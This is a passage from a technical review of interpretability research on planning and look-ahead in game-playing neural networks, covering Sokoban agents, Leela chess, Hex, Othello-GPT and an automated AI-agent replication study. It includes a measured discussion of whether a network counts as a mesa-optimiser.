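The winner-takes-all pattern also forms early in the main network, within 19 million steps, or under 1 per cent of the training run. At 10,000 steps a second, that takes about half an hour, so researchers could study how it forms in many seeds. Bush and colleagues saw a similar development over the first 50 million steps of their own agent's training, when saved versions with more readable plans also gained more from thinking time. Both would tend to rise during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

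A network can have a plan without repeated computation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues decoded box directions from a feedforward ResNet with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent when they combined all its layers, compared with 63.9 per cent for the best single layer. The plan formed across the early and middle layers, but because the network had no memory, it didn't improve from one step to the next.

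### AI agents repeat the study

Sokoban's small networks and fast simulator also suit automated research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the environment, a trained network and the question of whether such networks form plans. They withheld Bush and colleagues' findings from the agents and disabled web access. The team, called Station, consisted of six agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and used about 44 hours of experiment time per run.

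Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8 per cent. Other AI research systems with at least as much experiment time recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent.

| Type of finding | Parts | Share recovered by Station |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents future moves | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
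| Edits to the plan change behaviour | 3 | 60.5% |

Station missed bidirectional planning, although the path-channel study found weights that extend routes in both directions. The miss therefore isn't evidence against bidirectional planning, but it suggests that the pattern is much harder to notice than the plan itself.

The score measures agreement with one paper. To earn full marks, a team had to probe a small patch of memory, steer the network with the probe's vectors, and test it on levels with both a short and a long way to finish. A team that went directly to the path channels would have lost points because it used no probe. The models may also have seen the original paper in training, although the other systems' low scores suggest that this wouldn't have been enough to score well. Chung is an author of both papers. Another author of the original paper graded six reports without knowing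 which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgements.

### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues say that the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues doubted this in their 2024 study because they had not found several plans at once or a value attached to each plan.

The researchers looked for separate values for rival plans in the critic's predictions of future reward. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in these predictions. Probes that read single squares explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent, and their readings showed no sign of separate values. The researchers think the whole-board probe was in effect counting the squares the agent was going to step on.

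The path-channel study found the missing comparison in the activations at the box's square. In the two-route example, the activations represent both routes at once, and the choice depends on which direction is more active at that square. A search for predicted reward would have missed this because the activations don't represent reward.

When planning the route of a single box, the network does something close to search. It develops alternative routes, drops those that run into walls and keeps one. It tests whether a route connects, but there is little sign that it estimates how good the result would be, so whether this counts as evaluating outcomes depends on how strict the definition is.

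Some of Bush and colleagues' examples fit this weaker description. In five levels, they opened a shorter route by removing a wall after the network had formed a plan. The plan changed to the shorter route in three levels and stayed the same in two. A network that compared the two routes by length should have switched every time. In a winner-takes-all network, an established route can suppress a better one that appears later.

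Solving a whole level also requires the network to assign boxes to targets and decide which box to move first. Neither group has shown that it compares complete solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues say their account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes. In one simple level, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

### An internal optimiser?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The paper identifies the network's planning process as the reasoning and the strength of its path activations as the value the network optimises. The paper adds that this value differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty of 0.1 points per step.

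The evidence for the difference comes from a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. The researchers started the network with both routes drawn except for their last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore favours whichever route connects to the target sooner or more strongly.

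In normal play, this usually produces the same choice as the step penalty would, because routes grow one square at a time and a short one tends to connect first. The 13-square route loses at least 0.6 more points, but training put little pressure on the network to compare the lengths of half-finished routes, because it rarely had to. An observer judging only by behaviour would conclude that the network chooses routes by length.

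"Value" therefore only loosely describes the path activations. They reflect whether a route reaches a target, but also how straight it is, how soon it connects and whether it starts in a direction that the weights favour. The paper acknowledges most of these differences from an ordinary value function. It would be equally accurate to say that training produced a fast method of drawing routes from boxes to targets, which usually finds short ones. The critic appears to track the number of remaining steps, but it doesn't choose the route. There was a similar mismatch between the CoinRun agent's critic and its actor.

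A better test of the claim would change the goal and leave the planning process alone. If the network had a separate representation of what it was trying to achieve, researchers could edit that representation, and the same process would plan routes to something else. They could try this with the channels that mark targets, but the result would be hard to interpret because the edit might only change where the network registers a target, as with the cheese in the Procgen maze.

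Standard Sokoban can't resolve this because it has only one kind of goal object. Any box can go on any target, and every target is worth the same. An agent that wants every box on a target and one that wants every target filled will make the same pushes throughout training. Adding a spare target would make the second goal impossible to complete, but both agents would still have reason to push every box onto a target.

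Coloured boxes and targets would make it possible to test which of two goals an agent had learned when both fit its training levels. For example, red boxes could always start nearest to red targets in training, so that "match the colours" and "use the nearest target" call for the same pushes. In the test levels, red boxes could start nearer to targets of another colour, so that the two goals call for different pushes. Finding exact solutions would take more computation, because the 38 million arrangements of an empty 8×8 board become about 229 million with two boxes in each of two colours, and about 915 million with four boxes of different colours.

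## Chess: look-ahead in the Leela network

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's developers only wanted it to win at chess, whereas researchers trained the Sokoban agents to study planning. If Leela's network looks ahead, look-ahead can arise in a strong system that nobody built for planning research.

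### A strong network with one token per square

In normal play, Leela's neural network guides a tree search, a separate program that tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. A bot that used a slightly smaller network without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

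The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network DRC(3,3). It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations. To score a move, it uses only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store future moves on the squares they involve, so they looked there.

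This layout also helps researchers interpret features. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found features in a related network that respond to tactics such as forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. The researchers couldn't make sense of some features from a list of positions alone, but could once they saw which squares activated them.

The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from recorded games in which an earlier network guided the search. For each position, it learned to predict the share of the search's tries that went to each move. Unlike the model-free agents that play Sokoban, it therefore learned to imitate the result of a search, which encourages look-ahead more directly than reward alone would. But the shares cover only the present move, so this training target doesn't require the network to represent later ones.

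### Puzzles in place of exact solutions

Nobody can compute the best move in most chess positions, so researchers use puzzles. Lichess generates them from human games, using computer analysis to find positions where only one move keeps the player's advantage. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. If the line ends in a forced checkmate, a program can confirm the checkmate by checking every reply. Otherwise, the solution depends on a chess program's evaluation.

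Researchers can roughly control the depth of look-ahead by choosing the length of the line. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so a three-move line is the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A longer line may require more look-ahead, but a player can also find the first move by recognising a familiar pattern.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that predicts what a human would play and takes the player's rating as an input. As the rating rises, attention heads in deeper layers contribute more to the network's output. This shift toward deeper layers was larger for a puzzle's solution than for the best other move in the same position, by 0.15 layers for a checkmate in one move, 0.10 for a checkmate in two and 0.12 for a checkmate in three, with overlapping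 error ranges. The difference therefore didn't increase with the length of the checkmate. However, Litman measured a change with rating, not the total computation that each puzzle needs.

### Selecting positions with a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules couldn't solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles of at least three moves and filtered them using a much weaker chess network with only 390,000 weights.

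| Condition for keeping a puzzle | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The weak network gives each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% | Remove puzzles that simple rules can solve |
| Leela gives each of the player's moves at least 50% | Make sure that Leela finds the line |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50% | Make the player's next move predictable |

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent. The method needs no human ratings of difficulty, and researchers could use it in any environment where they have a strong and a weak agent.

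### Patching one position

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. To find out where the network keeps the information behind the knight move, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the position, here on h6, that turned the knight move into a bad one.
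2. They ran the network on both positions and recorded the activations.
3. They ran it on the original position again, but at one layer replaced the activations on one square with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how much less probable the knight move became.

They repeated this for every square and layer. In the early layers, h6 mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers it was g6, because the network uses the activations there to score the knight move.

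The test depends on choosing the right change to the position. A black pawn that attacks g6, for example, would make the knight move bad for an obvious reason. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred changes per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the best move to below 10 per cent but barely changed the weak network's output. From these, they chose the one that changed it least.

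The researchers measured the effects in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the landing squares of the player's two moves, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

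The network's choice therefore depends on information at a square that matters only later in the sequence of moves. Patching doesn't show what that information is. It could be that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, or just that h4 is undefended and in line with the black king.

### From the later move to the present one

Jenner and colleagues then patched each attention head separately. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, which control how much information each square receives from every other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example).

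Setting that single weight to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. This was a far larger reduction than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero produced. In those puzzles, the choice of the current move therefore depends heavily on information from the square of a later move.

Jenner and colleagues found that some of the network's 360 heads follow the moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In another experiment, on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. They left the link to the piece's current square intact, so the network could still evaluate the move itself but not what would follow from it. This reduced the log-odds by at least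 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect.

This is the best evidence that the network evaluates the consequences of a future move. If the network had only detected that h4 was undefended, the rook heads would have had no special role there, because no rook is on h4 yet.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. The probe takes the first move's landing square, t₁, as given and scores every square y as

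(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c,

where h_y is the activations at y, and U, V and c are learned. It has the same form as the calculation an attention head uses to decide where to look. After layer 12, its highest-scoring square was correct in 92 per cent of test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

The random-weights baseline rules out the possibility that the probe works out the move entirely by itself, but it is a weak control. Unlike a network with random weights, a trained network has learned which pieces attack which squares. In a puzzle with a forced reply, the probe may be able to identify the next move largely from those facts, even if the network doesn't look ahead. Probing a trained network that fails these puzzles would be a fairer comparison.

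### What the filters select

The filters favour sacrifices. When a player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it, the first two moves land on the same square, as on g6 in the example. This happens in 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the originals. Researchers also selected Boxoban's medium and hard levels because a network failed to solve them, so those levels may have a similar bias.

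The bias affects the results. Jenner and colleagues found generally weaker effects in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the single weight, so the head may have a different function there.

The filters also exclude every puzzle that Leela fails. This makes sense when looking for a plan, because researchers know which line to look for only if the network finds the right one. But without failures, they can't test whether the network always plays the right line when it represents it.

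### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each move gets a digit for its landing square, so "112" means the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
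|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The fifth move shows the same order. Patching its square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the last three moves follow the 112 pattern, and almost none in 11233 puzzles. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. This is consistent with L12H12's behavior, which in some patterns includes carrying information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

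The seventh move, which is the player's third after the present one, seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. "Seven moves ahead" also overstates the distance, because the count includes the present move and the opponent's replies.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Both lines had to have a clear continuation, and their important squares couldn't overlap. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Disrupting the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. Later moves in both lines therefore influenced the choice, but the effects were small, and each pattern had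 at most 111 puzzles.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into sparse features and listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of its top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of the combined list. The overlap fell to 1.6 per cent when the network strongly favoured one move. This suggests that BT4 processes its candidate moves largely in parallel.

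This evidence doesn't establish that Leela searches, because nobody has traced Leela comparing lines of play as clearly as the competition between path channels has been traced in Sokoban. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The blocked piece heads are evidence against simple pattern matching, but the look-ahead depends strongly on where pieces land, which suggests it is less general than an ordinary search algorithm.

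### Solutions that the network drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the kind of failures that Jenner and colleagues had left out. They applied a logit lens after each layer. This method removes what later layers would add and passes the remaining activations through the network's normal output stage to get move probabilities. In a tournament between the resulting versions of the network, the rating rose from 351 for the input stage to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 just before the last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

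In many puzzles, a middle layer preferred the correct move but the full network played a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to find the rest of the line once given the correct first move. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

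The lens gives 15 intermediate readings per puzzle, so a layer could sometimes prefer the correct move by luck. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.
- Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles.
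- A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

Look-ahead was therefore still working across the set as a whole. It is less clear how many individual solutions depended on it. The researchers tested this on forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led just before the last layer. Removing the weight in L12H12 made the correct move lose its lead in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, the move may have depended on other heads or on simpler cues.

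In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice just before the final feed-forward step. In 68.3 per cent, the network replaced it with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution.

To measure such a preference, they used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish for properties such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40 per cent to one that lowers it by 10, its preference is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on safety.

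They then weakened this preference by adding a direction, computed from ordinary positions rather than puzzles, to the network's activations. The best version reduced the weight the network gave to countering the opponent's threats just before the last layer. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, a much larger gain than random directions produced.

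The result shows that a shift towards riskier play is enough to bring back most of the lost solutions. It is weaker evidence that the shift works by uncovering solutions the network had already found. In the general set, steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 280 of the 519 were forgotten puzzles and 240 were not. Many puzzles require a sacrifice or an attack, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the solutions.

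Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network chose the safe move because its training target favoured that move. They ran the search that produces Leela's training data, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, so the error lies in what the network learned and not in the target. The part of the network that predicts the game's outcome also favoured the correct move in 97.0 per cent of cases, so two outputs of the same system disagreed, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun.

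The last layer still helps much more than it hurts, since removing it lowers the network's rating by about 600 points. A preference for safe moves probably helps in most games and fails in rare positions where the winning move looks reckless.

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7 per cent. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on that square had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Their account of the steps in between is based on this one position and on much smaller effects, some of only two or three percentage points.

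### Known answers and missing failures

A researcher who decoded the correct line in a forgotten puzzle and assumed that the network would follow it would have predicted the wrong move. A network can represent a plan that makes a move more probable but doesn't determine which move the network plays. To find out how often plans determine behaviour, researchers have to compare the two on levels the agent fails as well as levels it solves.

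They also need to know the right answer, because otherwise they can't rule out that the network was right to reject the decoded line. A forced checkmate in two rules that out. Chess puzzles can expose the gap because they have known solutions, and puzzles that end in checkmate expose it most clearly.

### Cheap to examine, expensive to retrain

Chess is the most realistic environment so far, and its lines can be long. But researchers can't set the planning depth directly, so they must search for suitable positions. From 4 million puzzles, Cruz obtained only about 2,200 with seven moves, and many patterns had too few examples to analyse. Stronger networks also leave fewer failures to study. Monroe and colleagues' largest network solves 93.5 per cent of a standard set of 10,000 puzzles in a single pass, and 97.2 per cent when it evaluates the position after every legal move.

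For most positions, the ground truth is only approximate, a problem that board games with exact solutions avoid.

Chess also has a single goal, so researchers can't place two candidate goals in different parts of the board. Forgotten puzzles come closest to separating two goals, because safe play and the best move differ in them, though they usually coincide. But these puzzles don't show that the network's goal is safety. A quiet move may still win in the end, and the network's prediction of the outcome favours the correct move.

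Leela's network can't repeat its computation within a pass or use thinking steps. Adding the tree search recovers forgotten puzzles, but the extra computation happens outside the network.

Examining the finished network takes little compute. Jenner and colleagues' experiments took about a day on a fast GPU, and Cruz's took two days on a consumer graphics card. Training takes far more, and the project depends on volunteers who lend their computers, according to an early appeal on Lichess, *Help LCZero become the strongest chess engine on Earth*. Monroe and colleagues report that generating games uses by far the most compute. In one Leela run, the search examined 600 positions for every move, so a game with 80 moves in total would need about 48,000 network evaluations. The 2 billion steps of a full Sokoban run would correspond to only about 42,000 such games, and each chess evaluation would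 use a far larger network.

Researchers can avoid most of this computation by training on recorded games, as Monroe and colleagues did. But nobody has trained Leela networks with many seeds or different training histories to see which kinds of look-ahead recur. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran all their interventions on a single network.

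## Hex and Othello: board games with adjustable size or known solutions

Programs can play some smaller board games perfectly, which they can't do in chess, so a researcher who decodes an agent's line of play can check whether it wins. Training an agent can also take less compute than in chess, and researchers can control how much by changing the board size.

### An opponent turns a plan into a tree

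In a maze or a Sokoban level, a plan can be a single list of moves because nothing moves except through the agent's actions. In a two-player game, the best next move depends on the opponent's reply, so a complete plan needs an answer to every possible reply. With ten legal moves in each position, a plan for a player's next three moves consists of one move now, 10 answers to the opponent's first reply and 100 answers after the second, or 111 in all. Finding the best plan by brute force would mean examining 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five moves, counting the opponent's two. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the general formula as wᵈ sequences for w legal moves and a depth of d.

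A program evaluates such a tree backwards from its end. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the rule as follows, here without the discount:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) − V(s′)].

V(s) is the value of position s to the player about to move, R is the reward if move a ends the game, and s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player.

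Hex contains a very small example of a branching plan. The players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Two of a player's pieces form a bridge if they share two empty neighboring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected even though the player hasn't chosen which cell to use.

Plans that branch on the opponent's replies are harder to decode. Bush and colleagues labelled each Sokoban square with what the agent later did there. In Hex, the same labels would record only the branch the opponent chose, so a probe that correctly read the agent's planned responses to two possible opponent moves would seem half wrong. Researchers can avoid this by choosing positions with one forced reply, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess, but then they study only plans that hardly branch.

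### Solved games, and what the solutions leave out

An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins with perfect play, but not necessarily how. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the outcome of every position that can arise.

| Game | What is known |
|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7 columns by 6 rows | Strong solution: the first player wins |
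| Checkers | Weak solution |
| Othello, 8×8 | Weak solution: a draw |
| Hex, any size | Ultra-weak solution: the first player wins |
| Hex, up to 9×9 | A program, MoHex, plays perfectly |
| Chess endgames with few pieces | Exact tables for every position they cover |

Othello is the most recently solved of the large games on this list. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that perfect play leads to a draw and built a program that never loses from the starting position. The proof had to examine only a small part of the game's roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, because it did not need to cover positions that the program's strategy avoids.

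That gap matters because a network under study chooses its own moves and will sometimes make mistakes. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) describes an intermediate kind of solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player follows a fixed optimal strategy. Takizawa computed one for 6×6 Othello, after an attempt to list every reachable position had run out of storage at over 4 trillion positions. Even this solution can omit positions where both players have made mistakes, which two imperfect networks will often reach. Late in a game, a program can solve such positions by searching the remaining moves, but researchers may have no exact answer to compare with a plan decoded during the opening.

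Connect Four doesn't have this problem. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) used one processor core for 47 hours to compute an 89.6 GB table that gives the result of every position. The computation required rises steeply with board size. By Böck's count, a 5×5 board has about 70 million positions, a 6×6 board 69 billion and a 7×7 board 162 trillion.

The 7×7 Hex solver that Boige and colleagues used reports only a win or a loss, so it rates a quick win and a slow one as equally good, and every move in a lost position as equally bad. Their Connect Four solver also counts the moves left in the game, so a researcher could use it to tell whether a network had found the fastest win.

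### What a larger Hex board costs

Like Leela, AlphaZero-style agents combine a network with a tree search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the result of the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 such agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

Jones rated the agents on a scale where MoHex's perfect play scores zero, then found the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training. Between random and perfect play, these best ratings roughly follow

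rating = 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the width of the board. Setting the rating to zero gives the cost of perfect play.

| Board | Operations needed for perfect play |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | About 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 5×5 | About 7 × 10¹² |
| 7×7 | About 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9×9 | About 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Each extra row and column multiplies the compute required by about seven. Even so, the fastest 9×9 agent took just under three hours to train on one consumer GPU, partly because Jones ran both the game and the search on the GPU. Twenty seeds would take about 60 GPU-hours. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, so a researcher can estimate how much compute a larger experiment will need. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to Connect Four and Pentago,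 but cautions that the same curves may not describe chess or Go.

Board size controls planning depth only roughly, because a larger board makes games longer and adds legal moves. Boige and colleagues used artificial games in which a designer can set depth and branching separately and knows the value of every position by construction. But a position in these games is just the list of moves so far, so there is no board on which to map a decoded plan.

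### Training in place of search

Jones also varied how many positions the agents could search before each move. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position, where the network plays on its own.

Jones measured only playing strength, which doesn't show whether the network had learned to look ahead itself. A network that had become better at evaluating positions without looking ahead would also need less search.

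Boige and colleagues showed that an agent without tree search can compete with one that uses it. They trained a network only to estimate the value of a position, without any tree search. To choose a move, their agent evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, which takes at most 49 network evaluations in 7×7 Hex and 7 in Connect Four. Its opponent was an AlphaZero-style agent that ran 512 search simulations per move. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), the simpler agent averaged +0.38 in Hex and −0.09 in Connect Four.

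They also used the solvers to measure regret, which is the value of the position minus the value of the chosen move. Regret is zero for any optimal move, even if the solver would choose a different one. The simpler agent's regret was lower than that of every AlphaZero-style agent in Hex and close to the best in Connect Four. Strong play in these games is therefore poor evidence that an agent searches deeply when choosing a move. The value network may still look ahead within a single pass, but they didn't examine its activations. No one appears to have repeated the Leela look-ahead experiments on a small solved game, although exact solutions would make the results easier to interpret.

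### Concepts in a Hex network

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined one of Jones's best 9×9 agents, whose network has eight layers of 512 neurons. The study looked for nine patterns that human players learn. Seven of these, including the bridge, help players connect their pieces or block a connection. The other two are dead and captured cells, where a move is wasted. A dead cell can't affect the result, no matter who fills it.

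For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained linear probes on each layer's activations to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they trained the same probes on boards with every cell moved to a fixed random position, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex.

They paired the probes with behavioural tests on 100 boards per pattern. In the bridge test, White plays one of the bridge's two cells, and Black must play the other or lose. The test needs this immediate threat of losing because the agent earns the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one. In one winning position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Without the threat, such a delay could be mistaken for a failure to understand the bridge.

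By the end of training, the agent could use all seven useful patterns to win, and the probes could detect most of them well. But the two methods disagreed in several ways:

- The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers how to use a pattern and the network learns it later. The behavioural tests included the search, while the probes read only the network, so part of the disagreement is between two different systems.
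- Probes for ladders, in which one player repeatedly blocks the other's advance along an edge, scored little better than the control, although the agent passed the ladder tests. Ladders occur in so few places that probes could also recognise them on the shuffled boards.
- The agent still made useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests for dead and captured cells. The probes were less accurate for these patterns too, but an agent that recognised a dead cell perfectly would have no reason to avoid it once its win was safe.

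The last case shows that a behavioural test may not reveal whether an agent is ignorant of something or indifferent to it. A probe alone can't reveal this either, and Lovering and colleagues did not edit the activations to find out.

Their results are also weak evidence of planning. The probes detect a pattern on the current board, not the moves that will follow from it, and a network that simply blocked any chain about to win would pass all the tests for useful patterns. Decoding a plan cell by cell would be harder than in Leela or the Sokoban networks because this network is fully connected and has no separate set of activations for each cell.

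### Othello-GPT: a board without a goal

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network predicted each move from only the list of previous moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. This rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

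Although the network never saw a board, nonlinear probes could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the labels were the problem. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and of the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels, and this could happen just as easily when probing for plans.

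Both groups edited the decoded board and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. In Li and colleagues' test, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. Nanda and colleagues reduced it from 2.72 to 0.10 just by adding the probe's direction to the activations. The network therefore uses the board it represents. It may also use shortcuts, because from about the middle of the game it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than it completed the board.

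Training did not reward Othello-GPT for winning. If ten moves are legal, the ideal prediction gives each a probability of 10 per cent, even if one of them loses the game. Later moves in the training games are also chosen at random, so planning ahead would not improve its predictions. The experiments reveal a representation of the current board, sometimes called a world model, but neither a plan nor a goal.

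Newer studies have mostly tested and extended this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support for it in seven families of language models, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses Othello-GPT to study how networks detect rule violations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary version of Othello-GPT with a "myopic" one, whose training does not encourage it to compute anything at one move that helps only with later predictions. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic version, though part of the difference may be because it also predicted moves less well. A network can evidently prepare information for later use without planning any moves.

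Li and colleagues trained another version on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games, whose players were trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares besides those that made a move legal. Looking ahead could have helped this version predict moves, but the study did not check whether it represented future moves. Comparing it with a version trained on the same number of random games would help test whether imitating good players produces plans.

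### Changing what counts as winning

Board games normally reward only winning, which makes it hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. Hex is an extreme case, since it can't end in a draw. The goals "connect my sides" and "stop my opponent from connecting" therefore have the same optimal moves in every position. A designer could separate these goals by adding cells that neither player may fill, which would make draws possible.

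Othello has a more natural pair of goals, which are to win and to win by as many discs as possible. Takizawa points out that these define different games and can have different optimal moves. With perfect play, a move that gives the largest margin also gives the best result among win, draw and loss. But an agent that kept choosing narrow wins when a solver could find larger ones would probably not be seeking the margin. Similarly, the wasted moves in Hex distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of winning quickly, and the Hex agent's delays fit the reward it received.

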